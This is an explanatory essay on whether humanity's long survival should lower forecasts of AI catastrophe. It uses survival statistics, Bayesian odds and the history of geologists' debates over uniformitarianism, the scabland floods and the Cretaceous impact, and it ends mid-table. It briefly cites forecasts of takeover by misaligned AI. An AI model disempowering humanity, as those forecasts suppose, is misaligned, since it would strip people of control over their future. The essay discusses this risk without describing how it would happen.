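# Should a long record of stability lower our estimates of AI catastrophe?

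## What does it mean to argue from a long record of stability?

To argue from a long record of stability is to infer that something will probably not end soon because it has already lasted a long time. People reason this way about old bridges and dormant volcanoes, and they are often right to. In the debate about artificial intelligence, some people use this argument to answer forecasts of disaster. They point out that the Earth is billions of years old, that humanity has survived ice ages and plagues, and that modern civilisation has outlived many predictions of its end. They conclude that we should seriously doubt a claim that a new technology will end humanity within decades, even before we look at the details.

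Forecasts of AI catastrophe are high by the ordinary standards of risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated 10% to 20%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between AI companies, lists others: medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, 25% from Samotsvety Forecasting for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 75% from the AI Futures Project for a world that develops AI at full speed. Some estimates are much lower. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%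 on average, and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%.

These people are not all forecasting the same event. In this report, an AI catastrophe is an event or process caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about something close to this, extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but that wording excludes a disaster that kills a third of the world's people and lets the rest recover. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines existential catastrophe more narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that holds world population below one million, or yearly output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. That definition excludes a future in which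 AI systems run everything and eight billion people live comfortably but have no say.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has four steps.

1. A system (the Earth, the human species, a civilisation) has lasted a long time without a catastrophe of the kind in question.
2. So its hazard rate has been low. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.
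3. The hazard rate will probably stay low.
4. So a forecast of AI catastrophe starts from a low prior, which is the probability someone gives to a claim before counting a particular piece of evidence.

Someone who accepts all four can still end up worried, because strong enough evidence about AI will overcome a low prior.

In *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a writer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Zed argues bluntly from the historical record. Insurers price risk from base rates, which measure how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases (the reference class). Zed writes that because the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Zed concedes that the past is only a limited guide to the future, but the rule is still too strong. The base rate of nuclear explosions was also zero the day before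 the first one in 1945. A more defensible rule would be to start from a low estimate, without specifying how low.

Each step can fail for a different reason. Inferring a low hazard rate from a quiet past is a statistical step, and its strength depends on how long the record is and on whether anyone could have survived to observe a different one. Inferring that the rate will stay low assumes that whatever kept things quiet still operates. The last step also assumes that AI catastrophe belongs in the same class as the disasters that are absent from the record.

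The disagreement about these steps was clear in 2023, when Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, work on the question together for eight weeks. Afterwards, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.12%, and the median concerned participant 20%. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone, when humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humanity will keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself. Several of the concerned participants thought AI would change the world so much that base rates were little help.

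The sceptics had a further reason for a low prior. They argued that extinction by AI needs a long chain of things to go wrong, and that long chains of specific outcomes rarely happen. (The concerned participants replied that survival needs a long chain of things to go right.) The sceptics' argument doesn't depend on how long humanity has lasted, so refuting the argument from stability would not refute it.

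A reader commenting under *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the forum post that announced the study, suggested that sceptics only need to point to the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain, in several steps, why the future will differ. Another reader replied that this was no excuse, since long arguments about how the future will go are usually wrong. Both points seem right. The concerned side has to make a more complicated case, and that complexity is still a reason to give the case less weight.

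### Four records

"It has lasted a long time" is true of several things, and people arguing about AI tend to slide between them.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has had life for most of that time. This is the longest record anyone can argue from, but it includes at least five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years. Life of some kind has persisted throughout, which gives little reason to expect any particular species to survive.

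The human record is far shorter. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* dates anatomically modern humans to around 300,000 years ago. Zed's count of zero comes from this record, and it depends on what one counts. If the question is about the death of a large share of humanity, the past looks worse, since the Black Death alone killed something like a third of Europe. If the reference class is mammals in general, extinction is normal. In Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, the palaeontologist Henry Gee puts the usual life of a mammalian species at about a million years, or roughly a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year. Gee doubts that the rule holds for humans, who he says might last for millions of years or be gone next week.

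Modern technological civilisation has existed for about 250 years if it begins with the steam engine, and for about 80 if it begins with nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) argues from this period, and especially from its failed predictions of doom, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's warning in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Mueller partly explains the absence of catastrophe by claiming that societies can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide to, so the argument rests on a causal claim as well as on the length of the record.

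AI systems in general use have the shortest record of all. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models to the general public, came out in November 2022, so the record is about four years long. Systems that carry out long tasks on their own have been common for less time.

Records of stability are shorter the more relevant they are to AI. Those long enough to be persuasive consist almost entirely of years in which there was no AI.

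### From records to rates

A simple formula connects the length of a record to the hazard rate. Survival analysis is the study of how the chance that something has failed grows with time, and its simplest model, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) sets out, has a constant hazard rate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is r in every year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is 1 − r multiplied by itself T times. For small r this is very nearly

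exp(−rT),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. At r = 1% a year the chance of no event is about 90% over ten years and 37% over a hundred.

A constant hazard has a half-life, the time after which the chance of having survived is 50%. At a hazard of 1% a year, the half-life is about 69 years, and the chance of survival falls to 80% after about 22 years. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* applies this model to AI programs working through long tasks, on the reasoning that a longer task has more steps and each step is another chance to fail.

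Engineers and earth scientists often prefer to use a return period, the average time between events of a given size or larger. At a constant rate r, it is 1/r, so a hazard of 1% a year has a return period of 100 years. The name misleads people into expecting such events on a schedule. A century without a "100-year flood" is quite ordinary, as the 37% above implies. The term fits extinction poorly, because extinction can happen only once and so has no average time between events.

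Hubinger's forecast of 10% in a decade is equivalent to a constant hazard of slightly more than 1% a year. If that rate had applied throughout each of the four records, these would have been the chances of no event:

| Record | Length in years | Chance of no event at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 4.5 billion | effectively zero |
| The human species | 300,000 | effectively zero |
| Civilisation since the steam engine | 250 | 8% |
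| Civilisation since nuclear weapons | 80 | 45% |
| AI systems in general use | 4 | 96% |

Humanity therefore cannot have faced a steady 1% yearly chance of extinction for its whole existence, and nobody in the AI debate thinks it did. The forecasters believe that a new hazard has arrived or soon will, and only the bottom row is a direct test of that belief.

### From evidence to odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

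odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

In a box of coins, one in ten is weighted to land heads 90% of the time, and the rest are fair. If we draw a coin at random, the odds that it is weighted are 1 to 9. It then lands heads five times in a row. A weighted coin does that with probability 0.59 and a fair one with probability 0.031, so the likelihood ratio is about 19. The odds become 19 to 9, which is a 68% probability that the coin is weighted. After ten heads in a row, the likelihood ratio is 357 and the probability is above 97%, even though only one coin in ten is weighted.

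Rare disasters are more like a different pair of coins, one with heads on both sides and one that lands tails on average once in a hundred tosses. Each toss represents a year, and tails represents a catastrophe. Ten heads in a row are certain with the first coin and about 90% likely with the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If we start at even odds, that run raises the probability that we have the two-headed coin from 50% to about 52.5%. Yet the second coin will more likely than not come up tails at least once in a hundred tosses.

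Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave AI a 10% chance of ending it will be able to claim they were "90 percent right". The complaint is fair because such forecasts are very hard to refute. But the coin calculation supports the forecasters. They should mostly expect a decade without catastrophe, so such a decade should count very little against their forecast.

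The years before AI are even weaker evidence. The hypothesis that AI brings a new hazard of 1% a year and the hypothesis that it brings none give the same probability to 300,000 years of survival without AI, so the likelihood ratio for that period is 1 and the odds don't change. Defenders of the argument can reply that the long record is evidence of something that carries over into the age of AI, such as human resilience or the capacity for restraint that Mueller describes, and that this makes any new hazard likely to be small. They may well be right, but they need to give reasons to think that the old protection works against the new danger.

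The rule also shows how much depends on the prior. To move from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, the median sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues would need evidence about 200 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. If the prior is exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Zed presumably means a very small number, in which case somebody has to say which one. One in a thousand and one in a billion both feel like "almost nothing", but reaching the same final probability from one in a billion takes evidence about a million times as strong.

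### Why geology is the test case

Geologists have also argued from a long record of stability. From the middle of the nineteenth century, largely under the influence of Charles Lyell, most of them presumed that slow, familiar processes had shaped the Earth, and they were suspicious of claims of sudden catastrophe. They had an enormous record to appeal to and sound reasons for their caution. During the twentieth century they revised the presumption because the evidence for some sudden catastrophes became too strong to reject.

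Sceptics about AI rely on a similar assumption. Rosenberg and colleagues found them "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly", and 80,000 Hours likewise describes them as tending to see change as gradual, while concerned experts expect abrupt shifts. Geologists were arguing about the past, so they could examine craters and sediments, but a future catastrophe has left no evidence to examine. Their experience is useful here because we can check who was right. Geologists accepted some claims of ancient catastrophe and rejected others after examining the evidence.

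## What did geologists mean by uniformity?

Geologists have used "uniformity" for at least four claims about the Earth, and an argument from a long record of stability depends on the more doubtful ones. The claims go back to James Hutton in the late eighteenth century and Charles Lyell from 1830. Both wanted to explain the Earth's surface by causes that people can observe, such as rivers, waves, earthquakes and volcanoes.

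Hutton started from the fact that plants need soil, yet water is always washing it off the land, as an essay in Inference recounts. Unless something makes new land, the continents will eventually wear away. He proposed a cycle in which the debris settles on the sea floor and turns to rock, and heat from inside the Earth then lifts it up again. In *Geological Reform*, the biologist Thomas Huxley (1869) quotes Hutton's conclusion that the rocks show "no vestige of a beginning" and "no prospect of an end". Huxley adds that Hutton meant the evidence did not reach back to a beginning, not that the world was eternal.

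Lyell's *Principles of Geology* (1830–1833) went further than Hutton had. Lyell argued that ordinary earthquakes, given unlimited time, could raise and tilt any mountain range. William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, wrote in *History of the Inductive Sciences* (1837) that Hutton had never said the forces that raise continents were no stronger than today's earthquakes.

Their opponents held to catastrophism, the view that sudden, violent events did much to shape the Earth. The most eminent was the French anatomist Georges Cuvier. Around Paris, he found layers with freshwater shells alternating with layers with marine shells, and inferred a series of great revolutions. Other evidence also seemed to support catastrophism. The fossil species in one formation were often entirely different from those in the next. In parts of England, steeply tilted and crumpled coal beds lay under much flatter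 beds of broken rock, as if an upheaval had come between them. The French geologist Léonce Élie de Beaumont argued that whole mountain chains had risen suddenly, at long intervals. Some who agreed with him thought each rise had sent huge waves across the land.

In an anonymous 1832 review of Lyell's second volume, Whewell asked whether geological changes had been "on a long average, uniform in their intensity", or whether violent epochs had alternated with calm ones (quoted in Romano, 2015, *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*). He called those who held the first view Uniformitarians and those who held the second Catastrophists. The phrase "on a long average" leaves room for isolated disasters, such as great earthquakes. Lyell accepted that these had happened and denied only that short worldwide convulsions had caused most of the changes.

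### What Lyell had seen

Lyell had evidence for his preference for slow change. In Sicily in 1828, he found a limestone so thick and regular that any geologist of the day would have called it ancient. But it was full of recent shells, and the marl beneath it contained species that still live in the Mediterranean. On the island of Ischia, he found shells of living species 2,000 feet above the sea. The land had therefore risen a long way since today's species appeared, in a region where earthquakes were still common.

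Geologists had also found, by examining rocks in neighbouring counties, that some apparent catastrophes were gaps in the local record. The break above the English coal beds is abrupt in some places, but in Yorkshire, Durham and Cumberland intermediate layers fill the gap and one formation changes gradually into the other. I think results like this should make anyone suspicious of the next claimed catastrophe.

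Whewell accepted the evidence and agreed that geologists should not invent catastrophes, but objected to Lyell's view that a theory was better if it made past causes no stronger than present ones. Whewell argued that geologists had to infer the size of a cause from its effects, and that always preferring more time to more force was as biased as the reverse. He also asked why anyone should assume that people had been watching for long enough "to obtain the average of forces" that vary over immense periods.

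Whewell gave no numbers, but suppose that a certain kind of convulsion occurs at a constant average rate of once every 100,000 years. The chance that 5,000 years of written history contain none is exp(−0.05), or about 95%, yet 300 million years of rock would contain about 3,000 of them. A calm human record could therefore be a poor guide to what had shaped the Earth.

### Four kinds of uniformity

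In 1972 the historian Martin Rudwick separated four claims in Lyell's *Principles*, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould adopted the division in 1987.

1. Uniformity of law: the laws of nature are the same at all times and places.
2. Uniformity of process: the processes that shaped the Earth in the past are the ones we can observe now.
3. Uniformity of rate: those processes have always worked slowly and at about the same intensity, so that large changes are the sum of many small ones.
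4. Uniformity of state: the Earth changes without going in any direction, and has always been broadly as it is today.

Romano reviews the list and fully accepts only the first item. Every science assumes it, and nobody can reconstruct the past without it.

The second is partly true. Ripples in ancient sandstone look like ripples on a modern lakeshore, and geologists are right to explain both in the same way. But over Earth's history some processes have stopped and others have started. Before there was life, for example, no plankton sank to form sediment on the sea floor.

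Romano calls the third claim definitively falsified, citing the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago and the giant floods that once crossed Washington State. Romano also observes that single disasters don't contradict Whewell's original uniformitarianism, which allowed for them. These statements can both be true, because an impact refutes the strong claim that everything has always happened slowly, but not the weaker claim that slow processes formed most of the rocks. The weaker claim offers little reassurance about extinction, though, since a single disaster could cause it.

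The fourth claim had the least support even in Lyell's time. Fossils appeared to show a direction in the history of life, which Lyell at first denied. The geologist Henry De la Beche mocked this view in a cartoon of a Professor Ichthyosaurus lecturing on a human skull in a future age of reptiles. Lyell accepted evolution in the tenth edition of the *Principles* but continued to defend a steady state for the rest of geology.

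### Constant laws and changing intensity

Gould had made a simpler division in 1965. Substantive uniformitarianism is the claim that geological change has always happened at roughly the same rates and intensities. Methodological uniformitarianism is the assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. Gould thought the first was false and the second was true but unnecessary to mention, because geologists no longer had to prove that they were scientists.

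In 1987 Gould also accused Lyell of having "pulled a fast one". According to Gould, Lyell used the word "uniformity" for both constant laws and constant rates, then argued that since every scientist must accept constant laws, every scientist must accept constant rates as well.

Lyell's own writing gives the charge some support. *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow 2026) quotes passages from the *Principles* that describe how early peoples took eclipses, earthquakes, floods and comets for supernatural omens, until they learned that all of these follow fixed laws. Lyell inferred from this history "the undeviating uniformity of secondary causes", where secondary causes are the particular physical causes through which the laws take effect. But the history supports only the claim that events follow laws, and a flood that destroys a city follows them too.

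Adam Sedgwick, president of the Geological Society of London, made this objection in February 1831, when only the first volume had appeared.

1. The primary laws of matter do not change. Sedgwick and Lyell agreed about this.
2. What happens at a given time depends on the laws and also on how matter is arranged for them to act on.
3. Those arrangements change, and nothing in the laws implies that human beings have already seen every arrangement that can occur.
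4. So the same laws may produce much more violent effects at one time than at another.
5. Whether they ever did so is a question for the rocks.

For example, gravity is the same before and after a dam fails, but the flow of water through the valley is very different. Sedgwick called constant intensity "an unwarrantable hypothesis" that no one had reason to think probable before looking at the evidence. He accused Lyell of limiting nature "by the poverty of our own knowledge".

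The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish whether any particular catastrophe happened. Sedgwick greatly admired Élie de Beaumont's theory that mountain chains rose suddenly, but the theory turned out to be wrong, since they take millions of years to rise.

Dresow, a philosopher of science, uses Sedgwick's speech to show that Gould was too hard on Lyell's readers, who had noticed the confusion at once. In 1854, Lyell's friend Roderick Murchison wrote that he agreed the laws of nature were constant, but that he found evidence in the Earth's crust of past "causes in action of much greater intensity" than anyone had witnessed.

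The same confusion can enter the argument about AI. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, but that assumption covers only the laws of nature, not the hazard rate.

### The clock and the cooling Earth

Huxley used a clock to show how steady causes can have sudden effects. A clock runs regularly, but it also strikes, and its hammer could set off a barrel of gunpowder. A clockmaker could even make it strike at irregular intervals and never twice with the same force. The mechanism would still be working evenly throughout. Huxley imagined two schools of clock-theorists, "one studying the hammer and the other the pendulum".

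Someone who had listened to such a clock only between strikes would have a long, accurate record of quiet ticking. They could learn almost nothing about the gunpowder from that record and would have to open the case to find out about it.

Huxley was answering the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who had accused British geologists of contradicting physics. Thomson used constant physical laws to argue that the Earth had changed. Heat flows out of the ground. If the Earth is simply cooling, it was hotter in the past, and at some point too hot for life. Thomson estimated that life could go back no further than about 100 million years. Huxley conceded the general point and doubted that any living geologist still believed in absolute uniformity.

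Huxley was less willing to accept Thomson's figure for the age of the Earth. He asked whether the Earth was only a cooling mass and whether it had cooled evenly. If not, precise mathematics would not help, because "what you get out depends upon what you put in". He was right to be doubtful. The Earth is about 45 times as old as Thomson estimated, and the calculation failed because it relied on wrong assumptions about the Earth's interior.

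Terms later introduced by the palaeontologist Simpson make Sedgwick's second step more exact. In *Historical science*, Simpson (1963) defined such a science as the study of "configurational sequences", the successive arrangements that matter has passed through. He later wrote of configurational causes, meaning that the same factors can produce a quite different result when arranged differently. Romano gives the example of the atmosphere, which once had almost no free oxygen. Grains of pyrite, an iron mineral, could then travel down a river and survive in its gravel, but today they would usually rust away first. The chemistry is the same, yet a geologist who assumed that ancient rivers behaved like modern ones would get them wrong, and the arrangement of human societies changes much faster than that of atmospheres.

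Geologists can also use the distant past to check whether the present is as stable as it looks. Dresow (2023), in *Actualism and Uniformitarianism*, discusses the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Reconstructions of its past behaviour now lead scientists to suspect that it is unstable.

### Lyell's eclipse and revival

Dresow's 2026 essay shows that Lyell's stricter doctrine had lost much of its following by 1900 and came back into favour only from the 1940s. This contradicts an important part of the usual short history, in which Lyell won and geologists believed in slow and steady change for about 150 years, until evidence for an asteroid impact changed their minds in 1980. Rampino takes something like the usual view in *Reexamining Lyell's Laws*, and presents the evidence for periodic catastrophes as a challenge to "long-standing dogmas within geology".

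Dresow thinks even "eclipse" may be too strong a word, because the doctrine had never been dominant outside Britain. The geologist Archibald Geikie wrote in 1897 that it had become almost universal in England during Lyell's life but had made little headway in the rest of Europe, and that few geologists anywhere still held it in its extreme form. Geologists on the continent were preoccupied with how mountains form, which Lyell's theory explained badly. Eduard Suess, the leading figure of the period, allowed for massive floods and large movements of the crust that nobody had observed.

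After about 1910, the dominant theory in the United States was Thomas Chamberlin's, in which a contracting Earth goes through periodic revolutions of mountain-building. Edward Berry, who still believed that physical conditions had always changed slowly, complained in 1929 that one protest could hardly shake "such a firmly established tradition" as Chamberlin's. According to Dresow's *The great heart of nature beats*, Simpson was still connecting the appearance of new groups of animals with such revolutions in 1944.

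Geologists in 1920 could accept many revolutions in Chamberlin's sense, which were long episodes of mountain-building, and still reject a disaster as sudden as an asteroid impact. Romano blames the Lyellian tradition for the cold reception of J Harlen Bretz's flood hypothesis in the 1920s. That tradition may well have contributed, but it can hardly be the whole explanation if uniformitarians were then a minority in American geology. The corrected history also means that geology is not an example of a science blinded by a single presumption of stability for a century and a half.

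The revival also changed the meaning of the word. Nineteenth-century geologists did not think of constant natural laws as a uniformitarian idea, since the catastrophists believed in them too. Dresow argues that the "back to Lyell" movement of the 1940s attached the idea to Lyell's name, and the second part of the 2026 essay covers how this happened. The meaning is still unsettled. *Discorditarianism* (2026) describes a modern version that includes generally comparable rates among its principles yet can accommodate any event, rapid or gradual. That version therefore gives no reason to expect a future without catastrophes.

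### Known causes first

The sensible part of Lyell's programme was a rule about which explanations to try first. Huxley credited uniformitarianism with having "compelled us to exhaust known causes, before flying to the unknown". Without such a rule, a geologist could explain any puzzling rock by inventing an upheaval of whatever size was needed.

Sedgwick knew the danger first-hand. In the same speech that criticised Lyell, he publicly recanted his belief, which he had also taught to others, that a single great flood had spread loose gravel over much of the Earth. It now seemed clear that the gravels were of different ages. Sedgwick admitted that geologists had grouped them together partly because they already had the Genesis flood in mind.

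The rule was also practical advice for working geologists. Dresow's 2023 paper quotes the historian Naomi Oreskes, who describes uniformitarianism as an instruction to go outside, find a process in action and compare its effects with what the past has left behind. Geologists can use this comparison to test a proposed catastrophe as well as to doubt it. For example, knowing what an ordinary river can move helps a geologist recognise a boulder that such a river could not have moved.

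In Bayesian terms, Lyell could reasonably give unknown causes a low prior. His mistake was to treat that prior as though it were close to zero, so he always explained evidence of violent change by assuming more time rather than greater force. Joseph Barrell, an American geologist who shared much of Chamberlin's outlook, offered a better version in 1917, treating uniformity as "a beginning for investigation", a baseline for measuring how far past conditions had risen above or fallen below it.

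## What evidence made geologists accept sudden catastrophes?

In the twentieth century, two cases did the most to change geologists' minds about sudden catastrophes. In 1923 J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, proposed that a huge flood had carved up part of Washington State, and other geologists took about forty years to agree. In 1980 a group in Berkeley, California, proposed that an asteroid had caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and eleven years later geologists identified the crater. Critics of both proposals had some good reasons for doubt, and much of the evidence that answered them emerged only after the original papers were published.

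### The scablands

Eastern Washington is a plateau of basalt, a dark volcanic rock, covered by thick wind-blown silt. Long strips of the plateau have no silt, only bare rock full of canyons, basins and steep-sided hills. Local people called this country scabland. It contains dry waterfalls, at least one of them higher than Niagara, and channels that cross the ridges between valleys. *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker 2008) recounts that geologists before Bretz generally thought an ice sheet had blocked the Columbia River and the diverted river had cut the largest canyon, the Grand Coulee.

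Bretz became curious around 1909, when he was a high-school teacher in Seattle and saw a new map of an enormous dry waterfall with no river leading to it. From 1922 he took students into the region every summer. They found that water had spilled over the ridges between valleys in hundreds of places, as if the valleys had been too small to hold it. Bretz thought the mounds of gravel high above the valley floors were shaped like bars, the banks of gravel that build up on a river bed. One large hollow, the Quincy Basin, had four outlets at about the same height. A river that cut down slowly would normally have settled into the lowest outlet and abandoned the rest, so the four outlets suggest that water poured in faster than any one of them could drain it.

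Bretz's first paper of 1923 described the landscape without proposing a catastrophe. His second that year ended with the sentence "It was a debacle which swept the Columbia Plateau." Bretz had just become an editor of the journal that published it, and Baker says in *J Harlen Bretz and the Cataclysmic Late Pleistocene Mega-Flooding Origin* that this let him approve the paper himself.

### The test downstream

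In 1925 Bretz reasoned that all the water from the scabland channels must have left through the valleys of the Snake and Columbia rivers. If those valleys had no trace of the great flood he proposed, Bretz wrote, "then the hypothesis is wrong".

Bretz estimated that the floodwater had stood more than 200 metres above the modern river at Wallula Gap, where all the channels converge. It had been at least 120 metres deep all the way through the Columbia gorge to Portland, Oregon, where it had deposited a gravel delta covering 500 square kilometres.

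Bretz's colleague D. F. Higgins then estimated the flow at Wallula Gap with the Chézy equation, a standard formula for water in an open channel:

v = C√(RS).

Here v is the speed of the water, S is the slope of its surface, and C is a number that depends mainly on how rough the channel is. R is the area of the water's cross-section divided by the length of bed and bank that the water touches, which in a wide channel is roughly the depth. Speed multiplied by cross-section gives the discharge, the volume that passes each second. Higgins calculated a discharge of nearly 2 million cubic metres a second, about ten times the average flow of the Amazon.

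The formula also explains how water could do so much damage on a modest slope. If C and S stay the same, a flow 100 times as deep runs 10 times as fast, because the bed slows a smaller share of the water. The old valleys on the plateau dropped about four metres per kilometre. That slope suited small streams, but it would have made a river a hundred metres deep extremely violent. Higgins's figure was still rough. Bretz (1969), in *The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland*, called such numbers speculations, partly because nobody knew how deep the gap had been before the flood.

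### The missing water

The flood was so large that it was hard to explain where the water had come from. Bretz thought a brief warm spell might have melted the ice sheet very quickly, or a volcano might have erupted under it, as happens on a smaller scale in Iceland. After spending the summer of 1926 searching, he favoured the volcano.

On 12 January 1927 the Geological Society of Washington devoted a whole meeting to Bretz's hypothesis. After his talk, several scientists, most of them from the United States Geological Survey, read out prepared criticisms. W. C. Alden, who had not visited the area, objected to the amount of water and to the claim that all the channels had formed together in a short time. James Gilluly had calculated that neither a warm spell nor a volcano could have supplied the discharge. G. R. Mansfield doubted that floodwater could erode basalt so fast. Bretz answered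 that basalt has vertical cracks, so fast water can pull out whole blocks without having to grind the rock away. Oscar Meinzer, who had studied the region, thought that the Columbia, swollen with meltwater, could have cut the channels in stages.

Gilluly's objection was fair, because a flood needs a source of water and neither of the sources Bretz suggested worked. A critic could accept every observation in Bretz's papers and still reasonably wait for a plausible source before accepting the flood.

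It would have been unfair to reject the flood, whatever the evidence, on the principle that geologists should not accept floods of that size. Bretz believed he faced this attitude, and wrote in 1929 that he had been "warned times without number that he will not be believed". The arguments Baker reports from the 1927 meeting are mostly about water, time and rock, so it is hard to find the attitude stated plainly there. Meinzer came closest. He accepted that the four outlets of the Quincy Basin were at the same height, but suggested that the river had cut them one at a time, at different heights, and that movements of the Earth's crust had later brought them level. That would have been a remarkable coincidence, and the explanation is attractive only to someone who already thinks a great flood almost impossible.

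Baker, like Romano, blames Lyell's influence for limiting what the critics would consider. But the critics also had ordinary reasons to be cautious, since Bretz had not identified a source for the water and at least one of them had never seen the area.

### Flint's ordinary streams

Richard Foster Flint of Yale University published the most serious rival account in 1938. He had made part of his reputation by showing that an earlier Yale geologist, James Dana, was wrong to explain the landforms of the Connecticut valley by an immense flood, so he knew from his own work that such claims could fail. He had also spent four summers in the field in Washington before publishing.

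Flint proposed that "leisurely streams with normal discharge" had made the scablands. In his account, meltwater streams flowed south from the ice. A landslide or a mass of ice then dammed the Columbia downstream, and a lake formed behind the dam. The streams dropped their gravel, filled their valleys, and wandered sideways over the deep fill and the ridges buried beneath it. When the lake drained, they cut down through the gravel and into the rock, keeping their courses across the ridges. Flint thought the remaining scraps of gravel, which looked like flood bars, were the edges of the old fill.

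This theory was ingenious because it explained the ridge crossings without deep water. But Ira Allison, a geologist at Oregon State College, answered in 1941 that gentle streams could not have dug such deep basins in solid rock. Allison also found that the lake sediments were younger than the gravels, so the lake could not have caused the gravel to pile up.

Flint also argued that the Snake River in Idaho had made similar scabland, and nobody thought that had required an unusual flood. In 1968 the geologist H. E. Malde showed that a catastrophic flood had scoured that stretch of the Snake too, when an ancient lake in Utah overflowed. Flint had taken the result of an unrecognised catastrophe as his example of normal conditions. The same mistake can occur in any argument from a record of stability if nobody has looked hard for exceptions.

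Bretz kept collecting evidence. Along the Snake River he found flood deposits 140 kilometres upstream of the nearest scabland channel, which meant that deep water had rushed up the valley. After a debate in the 1930s with another critic, E. T. Hodge, Bretz invited the audience to drive out and look for themselves. There he sieved the silt with a kitchen colander. It contained pebbles of basalt and of granite from elsewhere, but only below a certain height.

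### Pardee's ripples

The floodwater came from Glacial Lake Missoula, a vast ice-age lake in western Montana that formed when a tongue of the ice sheet blocked a river valley. Joseph Pardee of the Geological Survey had published a description of the lake in 1910, and in 1925 he wrote to Bretz to suggest it as the source. Bretz was reluctant to accept this because he thought that the flood was older than the lake, that ice had covered the 100 kilometres between the lake's dam and the scablands, and that the lake held too little water to fill all the channels. He had changed his mind by 1928, but he still had no proof that the lake had emptied suddenly.

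Pardee supplied that proof at a meeting in Seattle in June 1940. He had found ripples on the floor of a basin that the lake had once covered. They were shaped like those on a sandy stream bed, but they were made of coarse gravel and were up to 15 metres high and up to 150 metres apart. A still lake cannot make ripples like these, so the water must have rushed out when the ice dam gave way. The lake had held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water and was about 600 metres deep at the dam. Pardee did not say where the water had gone, but members of the audience linked it to the scablands in the discussion. Flint missed the talk. He later led a field trip to the scablands, where colleagues answered him at each stop with an explanation based on the flood.

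Higgins's discharge is also consistent with the volume of Pardee's lake. At 2 million cubic metres a second, 2,000 cubic kilometres of water would take about 12 days to drain. A lake a thousandth of the size would have lasted 17 minutes, and Gilluly's objection would have remained valid. The match is only approximate because the scabland channels begin well above the valley floor at the dam, so the deepest part of the lake could not have drained over the plateau.

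Bretz reasoned that if the same water had crossed Washington, it should have left giant ripples there too. He went back in 1952 with two colleagues, one of whom had the job of doubting every interpretation. Sagebrush made the ripples hard to recognise from the ground, but aerial photographs showed them in a dozen places. One set lay on a surface that Flint had described as a river terrace.

By the 1960s the evidence for catastrophic flooding was overwhelming, but a 1969 textbook still treated the question as controversial, and Flint's 1971 textbook gave the scablands a single sentence. The theory geologists accepted differed from the one Bretz proposed in 1923. He had argued for one flood, but the ice dam had formed and burst repeatedly, and he later counted at least seven. Geologists have since found traces of huge ice-age floods over much of the world.

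### The clay at Gubbio

*Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980) grew out of an attempt to find out how long a layer of clay near Gubbio, Italy, had taken to settle. The clay is about a centimetre thick and separates limestone full of Cretaceous plankton from limestone with a few tiny new species. The physicist Luis Alvarez and his geologist son Walter studied it with the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel.

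They planned to use iridium, a metal related to platinum, to measure how long a layer of sediment took to build up. Iridium is very rare in the Earth's crust, probably because most of it sank into the core, but it is much more common in meteorites. If meteorite dust falls constantly and at a steady rate, a layer that built up slowly should contain more iridium than one that built up fast.

The team bombarded samples with neutrons to make some of the atoms radioactive, then identified 28 elements by the gamma rays they gave off. The levels of 27 elements rose and fell together through the rock, and none of these doubled relative to the common pattern. Iridium, the other element, increased about 30 times at the clay, from 0.3 parts per billion to 9.

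Slow accumulation could in principle explain this, but only if everything except meteorite dust had stopped settling, perhaps because currents of exactly the right speed carried off the clay and left the dust. The team considered this too contrived, though they could not completely rule it out. They also checked several simpler explanations.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
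| Something peculiar to Italy | Measure the same boundary elsewhere | Iridium about 160 times background in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand |
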